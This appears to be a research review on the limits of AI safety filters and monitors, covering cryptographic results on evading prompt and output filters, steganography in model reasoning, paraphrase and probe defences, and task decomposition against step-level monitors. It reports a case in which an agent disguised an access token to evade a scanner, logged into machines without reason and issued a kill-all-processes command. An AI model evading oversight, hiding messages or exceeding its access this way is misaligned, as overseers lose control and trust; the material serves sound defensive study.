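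The maker of a puzzle can use its answer as the key to an encrypted message. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter can spend a million steps on each prompt and the model behind it can spend a billion. If the puzzle takes a hundred million steps to solve, the model can decrypt the message but the filter can't. The filter can see the whole encrypted message, but without the key it can't tell the characters from random ones.

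### The theorem on prompt filters

Ball and colleagues apply this to prompt filters in their Theorem 1. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied. If a shop's chatbot accepted only ten set questions, its filter could compare each prompt with the list, and there would be no way to hide a message in a prompt. They also require the filter to let nearly all innocent prompts through, since a filter that blocked everything would never miss a harmful one. The filter must be much faster than the model. The filter's builders can send the model as many test prompts as they like, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters.

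Under these conditions, there is a model and a source of disguised harmful prompts that the model acts on but the filter cannot tell from innocent ones. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, states the theorem more exactly. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. The model also gives its normal answers to almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it.

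The theorem has a simple consequence for the two error rates of such a filter:

recall on disguised prompts ≤ false-positive rate + δ

Here δ is a small quantity that shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get longer. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts would catch about 1% of the disguised ones, which is no better than flagging at random. Changing the threshold would not help.

"Much faster" is a strong condition. If ε were 0.5 and the model took 1,000,000 steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than 1,000 steps. The theorem guarantees that some ε exists but does not fix its value. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that the condition is realistic because guard models are much smaller than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, one of the largest guard models, has about 12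 billion parameters.

However, the theorem is about time, and a model's size is only a rough guide to how long it runs. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that solving a time-lock puzzle takes a minimum number of sequential steps, however many processors work in parallel. A larger model does much of its extra arithmetic in parallel, so a small guard model that reasons at length could take more sequential steps than a large model that answers immediately.

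Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for more powerful filters, including some that run longer than the model. In these versions, the model has to help the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker uses.

A filter could instead rewrite every prompt before passing it on, to try to destroy any hidden message. Ball and colleagues extend their result to these filters, but only for kinds of edits that some watermark can survive. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that shows which model produced a text. They acknowledge that no current watermark can withstand every edit, so the theorem does not rule out thorough rewriting as a defence.

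### The theorem on output filters

Theorem 4 (Theorem 2 in the conference version) concerns filters that read both the prompt and the model's answer. Ball and colleagues show that for any model, there is a modified model whose outputs are harmful by some standard of harm, but no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the original model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

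What can be proved depends heavily on the standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult and which can require far more computation than either could do. Ball and colleagues interpret this standard as whether an output eventually turns out to be harmful in the world. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. The harm might become clear only after a company had carried out the plan.

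The proof uses a strange standard of harm. Detecting harm under this standard requires solving a time-lock puzzle, which would take exponentially longer than the model's own running time, so no real reader could wait for the answer. The proof shows that such a standard is mathematically possible, but that is weak evidence that the harms people care about are equally hard to detect.

Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the output, so the theorem is no reason to expect a filter to miss a Social Security number in plain text. A practical case closer to the theorem is a leak in which the monitor may have a fraction of a second to decide whether to pass a message, while the recipient can spend a week unlocking it. Stolen records are usually still valuable a week later. The conference version similarly concludes that output filters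 fail when they have less computing power than the recipient. An operator could also spend a week on saved messages, which might expose the leak but would not undo it.

### Some models or all models?

Popular accounts have stretched these results. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". The theorem shows that for any ordinary model, someone could build a malicious version that no fast filter can protect. The malicious version has a routine that looks for puzzles, solves them and obeys the messages inside. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such a routine. Marinov and Fitzgerald are more careful than the popular accounts, and note that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack.

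Ball and colleagues admit that their model may seem contrived. Their best reply is that a regulator or customer who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside it, so one counterexample defeats any general guarantee. This is convincing for a model from an untrusted developer, but it matters less to a company that trained its own model and has good reason to believe that nobody added a hidden routine.

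They also point to the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. For example, experts had regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical edge case, but in 2016 a thief used it to take more than $60 million. This example was easy to pick in hindsight, though, and it doesn't show how many theoretical weaknesses never led to an attack.

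The other evidence from Ball and colleagues is experimental. Some language models have behaved differently in training than in use, which suggests that unusual modes of behaviour can arise without anyone building them. Ball and colleagues accept that this does not exactly match their construction, and it is far from a routine for solving puzzles. They also found that two real guard models missed many encoded requests. The encodings were simple ones that a filter could learn to decode, so these misses do not show that the gap is unavoidable.

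Theorem 1 also does not cover a monitor that reads an agent's tool calls. A prompt filter makes one decision, before the model starts work, while this monitor may see the harmful action itself, even if nothing flagged the request that led to it. Theorem 4 is closer to this case, but it matters only if the harm is hard to recognise from the action.

### The cryptographic assumptions in 2026

Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles remain slow to solve. That assumption is worth re-examining because AI models found new attacks on several kinds of cryptography in 2026.

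The squaring puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, a common encryption scheme, so anyone who could factor RSA numbers quickly could take the shortcut. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the version that online finance uses.

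In September, *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) had described an attack on a basic form of RSA as "not very practical yet". Such an attack does not necessarily reveal the two primes that the shortcut requires. None of these announcements discloses a way to break the squaring puzzle, though outsiders cannot check the findings the companies have withheld.

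A large quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle by factoring the number. Ball and colleagues therefore mention newer puzzles based on learning with errors, a problem that involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic's research produced a quantum attack on some versions of this problem that use lattices with extra algebraic structure.

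The attack is apparently too slow to use even on a working quantum computer (Aaronson, *Now It Can Be Told*, 2026). Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) treats this as meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems that use them. The evidence that puzzles relying on unstructured lattices are secure therefore still stands, but any puzzles that rely on structured lattices are less secure in theory than they seemed.

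In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) warns that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break the systems that depend on it. Similarly, if someone found a fast way to solve every time-lock puzzle, Ball and colleagues would lose their proof that fast filters can fail, but that would not prove that fast filters work. The recoding argument would still hold because it does not use these puzzles.

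### Intelligence and judgement

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They compare a design that separates the two to a brain in a vat, with one filter checking its inputs and another checking its outputs. A filter weaker than the model can miss a danger that the model can understand, so they argue that judgement may have to be part of the model.

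This puts them at odds with Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals. One of its uses would be to check the actions of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that a guard as powerful as the model would raise the same problem of trust.

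These replies rely too much on computing time as a measure of usefulness. Two systems can take similar numbers of steps and still be good at different things, so a guard that can judge an agent's work may not be able to do that work. A guard can also help simply because it is separate from the agent, since an attacker who hijacks the agent through a web page has not automatically hijacked the guard.

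The proofs also don't show that judgement inside the model would work any better. The model in Theorem 1 has enough time to read the harmful request. It complies because its makers built it to comply, so greater intelligence would not make it refuse.

The conference version draws a more practical conclusion, that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's. From this, Ball and colleagues infer that spending on safety should match or exceed spending on capability. The theorems support only part of this. They show that a much faster filter without such access cannot offer a guarantee for every model, but they do not show that a slower filter with access could. Marinov and Fitzgerald say that even an equally powerful filter might be open to attack. A limit on the steps a filter takes per prompt also provides little basis for deciding how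 a company should divide its budget.

Glukhov and colleagues are less hopeful about access to internals. They left out methods that read a model's internal states, such as activation probes, because these give only indirect evidence of what a text means and an attacker may be able to fool them. Neither group has proved whether looking inside the model would be enough.

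## Can hidden messages in ordinary-looking text be detected?

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text so that only the intended reader knows it is there. In 1983, the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated it with the "prisoners' problem". Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will send them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message, so their letters have to appear to be about something else.

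Encryption would hide what the prisoners' letters say, but the warden could see that the letters were encrypted and separate the prisoners for that alone. Base64 and similar encodings would be worse, because the result also looks odd and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it.

A monitor that reads an AI agent's output is in the warden's position. Alice is the agent, or an attacker who has hijacked it, and Bob is whoever reads the agent's emails, code or web posts.

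### The least a detector can miss

In 1998, Christian Cachin published a limit on how well the warden can detect hidden messages. A fuller version, *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), treats each of Alice's letters as a random draw. Her letters follow a probability distribution P when she is hiding nothing and another distribution, Q, when she is hiding something. The warden sees a letter and has to decide which distribution it came from.

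The limit depends on the relative entropy between P and Q, which measures how different they are:

e = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum covers every possible letter x, and e is zero only if P and Q are identical. Cachin uses base-2 logarithms, but with natural logarithms his result for a detector that never raises a false alarm is

miss rate ≥ exp(−e)

The proof uses the fact that no calculation can increase the relative entropy between two distributions. The warden calculates a verdict from the letter, so the relative entropy between the verdicts on ordinary letters and on letters with hidden messages is at most e. With no false alarms, an ordinary letter passes with probability 1, and a letter with a hidden message passes with probability m, the miss rate. The relative entropy between those verdicts is ln(1/m), so ln(1/m) ≤ e and therefore m ≥ exp(−e).

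Suppose that e is 0.001 for each message and that the messages are independent. Their relative entropies then add up:

| Messages | Total relative entropy | Minimum miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.05 |

A real detector may miss more than this. Accepting some false alarms barely improves detection for a single message. Cachin's more general inequality implies that a detector that flags 1% of ordinary messages could catch at most about 1.5% of those with hidden content.

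Reading more messages helps much more, but only if Alice keeps hiding things. The table assumes she hides something in every message or in none. If she hid something in only one message in 3,000, and the warden didn't know which, the minimum miss rate would be at least 0.999.

When e is zero, hidden messages are statistically identical to ordinary ones. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary messages therefore also flags 1% of hidden ones, and a detector that never raises a false alarm never catches anything. Collecting more messages doesn't help, because the total of e across them is still zero. Unlimited computing time wouldn't help either, unlike in Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts, where filters fail because they run out of time.

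Cachin warns that such results depend on how well the model of ordinary text fits reality. If prisoners normally sent each other random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden because it looks exactly like random bits, but he points out that no warden would allow them to send random bits.

### No baseline for a model's reasoning

In Cachin's basic model, the warden knows what ordinary messages look like. An analyst who suspects that a photograph hides a message can compare it with untouched pictures from the same type of camera. A baseline is much harder to find for an AI model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts.

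Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting a baseline of innocent reasoning is circular, because researchers would first have to know which reasoning contains hidden messages. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so a baseline from one model may not suit another. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, has produced reasoning with word choices so strange that Anwar and colleagues can't tell whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at a code.

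Researchers often ask another language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss hidden messages that look normal and flag strange text that is a harmless by-product of training.

Statistical oddities are also weak evidence of a hidden message. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) distinguishes them from recovery of the message, which directly shows that information has leaked.

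### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose detecting hidden messages by looking at what a text helps its readers do. People and models hide messages for a purpose, so a reader who knows the code (the "receiver") should benefit more from the text than an equally capable reader who doesn't (the "sentinel"). When a model might be hiding its reasoning from its overseers, the receiver is the model itself, reading its own notes.

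The auditor chooses a task with known answers, such as a set of maths problems, and tests each reader with and without the text. The text's usable information for a reader is

I = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

The steganographic gap is the receiver's I minus the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's I gives the normalised gap, which is at most 1 as long as the text doesn't make the sentinel less accurate. For example, suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the sentinel's from 40% to 50%. Then I is 50 percentage points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 40 percentage points and the normalised gap is 40/50 = 0.8.

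In the formal definition, each accuracy is the best that any reader of that type could achieve. Auditors can replace accuracy with another measure of success.

Anwar and colleagues judged that current models were not yet good enough at steganography to test the measure, so they simulated steganography instead. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning on maths and other problems. The receiver saw the original, while the sentinel saw a version in which a simple cipher had replaced some of the words. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the share of ciphered words rose from none to all.

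In another experiment, researchers trained models to use code words while keeping track of a coin. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had never learned the code words, and close to zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model. Giving a sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap because the sentinel worked out the code more often.

The result also depends on the task. The cipher left numbers readable, so the sentinel could still use ciphered reasoning to solve maths problems, and the gap was close to zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being tested, which the researchers had inserted into the same kind of reasoning. An auditor who used only the maths task would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

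A text can still be harmful when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. In the data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The researchers rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model's decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the legitimate rule that income should exceed expenses.

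They found no positive gap, because an untrained model could use the tone of the summaries just as well. This is correct by their definition, since any capable reader could use the signal. But a monitor that searched the summaries for nationalities would have missed the discrimination.

The measure also works only if the auditor can show the same text to both the receiver and the sentinel and safely test their decisions. Any benefit from a hidden message has to appear during the test. If the auditor doesn't get the sentinel to perform as well as it can, innocent text can seem to contain a hidden message. A receiver that deliberately performs badly can hide a real gap between the two. When an agent is leaking data to an unknown outsider, the auditor has no receiver to test.

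All the positive gaps in these experiments came from visibly odd ciphers and code words. These gaps show that the measure responds to differences in what readers know, but not that it would catch a well-hidden message in ordinary prose.

### What current models can do

Passing on a hidden message is a different skill from reasoning in secret. To leak a card number in a hidden message, a model only has to conceal information it already has. In steganographic reasoning, it solves a problem step by step inside text that seems to be about something else, using each hidden result to work out the next.

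In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could hide messages, but their best example of hidden reasoning was models keeping track of a two-way switch through a few changes. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel tried to replicate this result in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) and concluded that it was probably not hidden reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues then compared how easily models learn the two skills. They tried examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts) and fine-tuning on finished examples. Another language model rated how suspicious the texts looked. With methods of hiding that could be applied to any text, the results were as follows:

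| How the models learned | Hidden messages | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, eight leading models | Several combinations of model and method were accurate and inconspicuous | Almost none were both |
| Reinforcement learning, one 35-billion-parameter model | Near-perfect after about 100 steps | 69% accurate after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% |
| Fine-tuning, six models | 95% accurate after 300 to 2,100 steps | 2.4 to 20 times as many steps, or not learned at all |

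When models failed at hidden reasoning, they usually got the first few steps right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed those steps without using the hidden text and copied out the results.

The exception was a packing problem in which the visible answer contained many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5, the only one of nine prompted models to succeed, solved the hidden task 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it could not write out reasoning. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter model learned the task within about 20 training steps. When the researchers changed one of its hidden results, the error carried through to later steps, which is good evidence that the model was relying on those results. Agents make many arbitrary choices in their ordinary work, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to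 these choices.

The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on what models can learn, because they taught the skill directly and used simple hidden tasks. But they trained mostly small and mid-sized models and tested the leading ones only with prompts, so the upper bound is least certain for the most capable models.

Models may also change how they write when training penalises certain words. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025), models trained against a pattern-matching monitor learned to avoid the words it flagged. However, Schulz and colleagues note that the models' reasoning stayed legible.

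Most studies of hidden messaging count a success when the receiver recovers the original message. A failure could therefore mean either that the sender didn't hide the message properly or that the receiver couldn't read it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested writing and reading separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 7,200 texts under six sets of instructions, and a program given each message checked whether the text contained it.

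In 168 cases, the program found the message but the model meant to read it did not. In 706 texts, the message took a form that the instructions had not spelled out. Gemini wrote 675 of these (28% of its texts), Claude wrote 23, and GPT wrote 8. The program could find them only after its designers examined what the models wrote and added new checks. An auditor who checks only for the expected form can therefore underestimate what a model is hiding.

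Models also differed greatly in how well they read hidden messages. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. But much of Claude's difficulty came from not knowing where to look. On another set of 72 texts, it recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after receiving more detailed instructions. So a monitor's failure to read a message is weak evidence that no message is there, especially if the monitor comes from a different model family than the writer.

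A correct answer doesn't prove that a model decoded every character of a hidden message. When researchers changed one character of the hidden message in each of 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the changed one in 4. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. In the first test, it may have been correcting what looked like a misspelling.

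These figures measure whether a message can be recovered, not whether a monitor would notice it. Some of the texts contained encoded strings in plain view. Still, the results from both groups suggest that operators should assume current models can hide messages in text, at least when instructed or trained to.

### Rewriting the text

If a monitor can't detect which texts contain hidden messages, an operator can have a separate model paraphrase all of them. This may remove anything hidden in the original wording.

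In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested whether rewriting a text removes hidden messages, using the strongest hiding methods they could build. In most of their experiments, GPT-4 wrote the texts and the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrote them. They recommend rewriting with a weaker model that the operator trusts, because a model capable of reading the hidden message might preserve it. Under the best conditions, rewriting left no more than about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text.

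At 3 bits per kilobyte, each kilobyte of text can encode a choice among eight options. That rate would make it hard to hide a long chain of reasoning, but a leak can be much shorter. A 16-digit card number contains about 50 bits, because its last digit is a checksum of the other 15. It would fit into about 17 kilobytes of text, or nearly 3,000 words, which an agent that writes reports all day could produce quickly.

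The 2023 figure also applies only to the methods that Roger and Greenblatt tried. In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025), Perry, Gupte and colleagues developed hidden messages that can survive paraphrasing.

In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that hidden messages can survive rewriting when they depend on features of the content that a faithful rewriter is supposed to keep. After ordinary rewriting, the receiver recovered the whole message from 30% to 99% of texts, depending on the model and the type of question. For a comparison method that relied on particular words, the range was 12% to 90%.

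The defence worked much better when the rewriter knew which feature to flatten. On science questions, this reduced the share of messages recovered in full from 99% to 41% for one model, from 92% to 20% for another and from 89% to 20% for a third. But the messages averaged only four or five bits, so the receiver could sometimes have guessed them. A real operator also may not know which feature to flatten. Zhou and May tested this defence on one feature and one set of questions, and they did not measure whether the original texts looked suspicious.

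In most of their tests, the same model wrote, rewrote and read each text, an arrangement Roger and Greenblatt advised against. When another model did the rewriting, recovery on maths problems rose by 29 percentage points in one case and fell by 38 in another. Banning written reasoning reduced the models' accuracy by 20 to 43 points.

Anwar and colleagues trained a rewriter to expose hidden content, rewarding it for reducing the steganographic gap without changing the receiver's answers. The rewriter nearly eliminated the gap by making the coded reasoning understandable to the sentinel. They tested this only on the coin task, where they knew the code and could measure the gap during training.

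Rewriting text can test for hidden messages as well as defend against them. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025), Fabien Roger of Anthropic took 10,000 correct maths solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase the reasoning. He then trained a base model separately on the originals and the paraphrases. If the original wording had contained useful hidden reasoning, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The results suggested that hidden reasoning played no significant part in solving these problems.

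Anwar and colleagues explain why such a test is hard to interpret. It would miss hidden content that survived the paraphrase, or a code that the newly trained model failed to learn. A poor paraphrase could also remove genuine reasoning steps and produce a false alarm.

If someone has trained a model to hide messages, further training may remove that ability. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes two models with about 8 billion parameters that had learned to hide information in their answers. Training them on 7,000 harmless examples reduced the accuracy of the hidden bits to 50%, the same as guessing. Operators could try this without first detecting a message, though two small models are limited evidence that it works in general.

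### Looking inside the model

A company may run an openly available model on its own computers to keep confidential data away from outside services. But someone could have trained the model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in the text it publishes. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could detect such a model from its internal states.

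Researchers trained five models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, to take a random four-character secret from the prompt and hide it in their answers. Between 38% and 62% of the answers conveyed the whole secret. This kind of training can change a model's output as little as ordinary fine-tuning does, so comparing distributions of text does not distinguish the two.

The auditor instead used activation probes, small programs trained to reconstruct secrets from a model's internal numerical states. The auditor placed the secrets in test prompts and flagged a model if the probes recovered them much better than they did from the original, unmodified model. A simple linear probe and a small neural network each caught four of the five models, and together they caught all five.

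Westphal and colleagues then trained the models to hide the secrets from linear probes as well. Afterwards, neither the linear probe nor the neural-network probe, which was not used in the training, flagged any of the five models. The models also became better at leaking, and 58% to 79% of their answers conveyed the whole secret.

The detection rule flagged a model only if the signal was unusually strong in every layer the auditor examined. Westphal and colleagues chose this rule to avoid wrongly flagging models, and acknowledge that an auditor could use a less conservative one. Such a rule might have caught some of the evasive models, but with more false alarms.

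Detection recovered when the researchers made the test prompts less varied. The earlier prompts had differed in wording and structure, while the new ones all followed one sentence template and differed only in topic. As the share of templated prompts in the test increased, the signal grew stronger, until both types of probe could distinguish all five evasive models from the originals. The models still leaked secrets accurately.

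This happens because an evasive model mixes the secret with incidental details of the prompt's wording. Westphal and colleagues compare this to the random "salt" that software adds to a password before scrambling it. The mixture changes with the wording, so the secret is easier for a probe to read when prompts follow a fixed template, which leaves much less to mix in.

A proof supports this, though it relies on a simplified description of the model's internal states. It shows that if the incidental variation contains fewer bits than the secret, after a small allowance for errors in the leak, the internal states must differ from those of a clean model. Each secret had about 81 million possible values, or about 26 bits. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference will be or whether a simple probe can find it, so the case for the method depends mainly on the experiment.

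The method checks a model before use and does not identify individual messages. It also requires access to the model's internals and to a clean original for comparison, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Westphal and colleagues studied one type of attack and trained the evasive models on varied prompts. Their experiments don't show how well the template test would work against an attacker who had prepared for it.

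## Why do checks on single steps miss what a sequence adds up to?

An agent can also get past a monitor without hiding a message in any of its text. In July 2026, OpenAI described a case from limited internal use of a model that works alone for long periods. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions and tried to recover them from the evaluation server. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then changed the token's form so that the scanner no longer matched it, and openly stated this aim to the user and in its reasoning.

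OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so OpenAI trained this one to remember them. The model then behaved well for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the whole trace for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

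To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other machines without a good reason while looking for a missing resource, and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The low rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

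OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. But it published no catch rate or false-positive rate, and the first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious. The model also doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The test is encouraging, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from reading whole traces.

### Decomposition

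Pramod and colleagues define decomposition formally. A user splits a goal h into requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", so the requests achieve the goal together but none achieves it alone. For example, an agent might look up a patient's ZIP code, gender and date of birth in three successive requests. Many people share any one of these, but Sweeney estimated that the combination uniquely identifies most Americans.

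Any job with several steps fits this definition, including harmless ones, and the steps can reveal more or less of the goal. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records and stealing data, to break into steps that reveal very little. The tasks average about six steps. Three guard models that saw one step at a time labelled about 97% of the steps safe. Human labels matched the guards' on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150 steps, so the guards were mostly right about what they saw. A more accurate guard with the same view would have done little better, because the individual steps contained little evidence of harm.

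The agents' own refusals also depended on seeing the whole task. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole, but only 6% to 17% when they received them in steps, with the conversation history cleared each time. These six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole, and between 43% and 68% when given them in steps. Their remaining failures were usually due to mistakes rather than refusals.

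### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor with memory can act on evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm at any one step. Statisticians measure the evidence in a step x with the log-likelihood ratio:

Z = ln(P(x | harmful session) / P(x | harmless session))

If a step is twice as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one, Z is ln 2, or about 0.7. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 3.0. No single such step triggers it. If the steps are independent, four add up to only 2.8, but a fifth brings the total to 3.5 and triggers the alarm. Together, those five steps are about 32 times as likely in a harmful session.

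This is a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories. If the ratios are correct, a harmless session has at most an e⁻³ chance, or about 5%, of reaching 3.0, however long it runs. An operator would probably want a higher threshold, because if one session in 10,000 is harmful, only about 0.3% of alarms with evidence of 32 to 1 would be real.

The sum is misleading when steps depend on each other. Suppose 80% of steps in harmful sessions look odd, compared with 40% in harmless ones, so an odd step again has a Z of about 0.7. If steps are independent, all five steps look odd in 33% of five-step harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. But an agent might spend all five steps reading parts of one file, so they all look odd or none do. Then 40% of harmless sessions have a sum of 3.5, because the monitor has counted one clue five times.

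A correct test would estimate how likely each step is given the steps before it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach for streams of model interactions. But the approach requires knowing how harmful sessions usually unfold, and operators have few real examples to learn from.

Harmless work also reduces the total. In the same example, an ordinary-looking step has a Z of ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, which more than cancels an odd one. If ordinary and odd steps alternate, the total never exceeds 0.7. The monitor's designers could allow for this by assuming that half the steps in a harmful session are ordinary work. But then 60% of steps in harmful sessions would look odd, against 40% in harmless ones, so each step would provide less evidence. The total would take about 37 steps on average to reach 3.0, instead of about 9.

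A long harmless opening causes a similar problem. Ten ordinary steps bring the total to −11, and the monitor would then need about 20 odd steps in a row to reach 3.0. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a rule called CUSUM that avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

After the running total returns to zero, five odd steps in a row are again enough to raise an alarm, whatever came before. However, each return to zero is another chance for a false alarm. With a threshold of 3.0, the theory guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 steps apart on average. Guaranteeing an average of at least a million steps would require a threshold of 13.8, which takes 20 odd steps in a row to reach.

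Many monitors use a simpler rule and raise an alarm as soon as one score crosses a threshold. Long sessions are a problem for this rule too, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of each other, it flags 26% of harmless sessions with 30 steps and 95% of those with 300.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold by counting false alarms over whole sequences. For example, an operator with 99 harmless sessions could keep the average false-positive rate at or below 5% by choosing a threshold that flags at most four of them. The guarantee holds only if future sessions resemble those 99.

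This single-threshold rule performed about as well as *E-valuator* (2025), a sequential test that runs at every step, and raised its alarms earlier. On wrong solutions to maths problems, it raised them about halfway through. This doesn't show that memory is unnecessary, because in the tests on conversations with several turns, a guard model had read the whole conversation so far before giving each score.

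The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies on one dataset with a detector trained for that task, but less than 80% on another with a general guard model.

### A lightweight monitor that reads the history

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a cheap monitor for decomposition in 2025. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, after each request a language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It stops the session once that probability crosses a threshold. The original study compared ten models as monitors and found that small models beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost when the small models were given worked examples or told to reason first.

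The Oxford researchers later ran nine of these prompts on new traces and included tool outputs in what the monitor read. The simplest prompt reached an AUROC of 0.945 on Gemma 4, an openly available Google model with 26 billion parameters. But the prompts with worked examples gave 10% to 31% of harmless traces the highest possible score, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within the 10% limit. The original study reported F1 and the share of attacks stopped, which don't show whether a monitor can meet such a limit.

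Asking the monitor to reason before scoring made it produce 38 to 113 times as much output. The reasoning raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 on Gemma 4 but lowered it by 0.004 to 0.024 on Qwen3.6, another open model, so it was not worth the added output for this task.

A monitor with memory also has to read more. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 30 messages, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 465. For 300 messages, the figures are 300 and 45,150. Using a small model can keep the computation manageable, and one with 2 billion parameters still scored 0.941 on decomposition when it read the full history.

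### The misuse-monitoring benchmark

The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues contains about 6,200 traces:

| Type of trace | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1,165 | The agent completes all the requests; 582 traces are harmful and 583 harmless |
| Decomposition with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | All are harmful |
| Refusal | 1,644 | The agent begins a harmful task and refuses partway |
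| Prompt injection | 2,828 | The agent obeys an injected instruction in 1,881 traces and ignores it in 947 |

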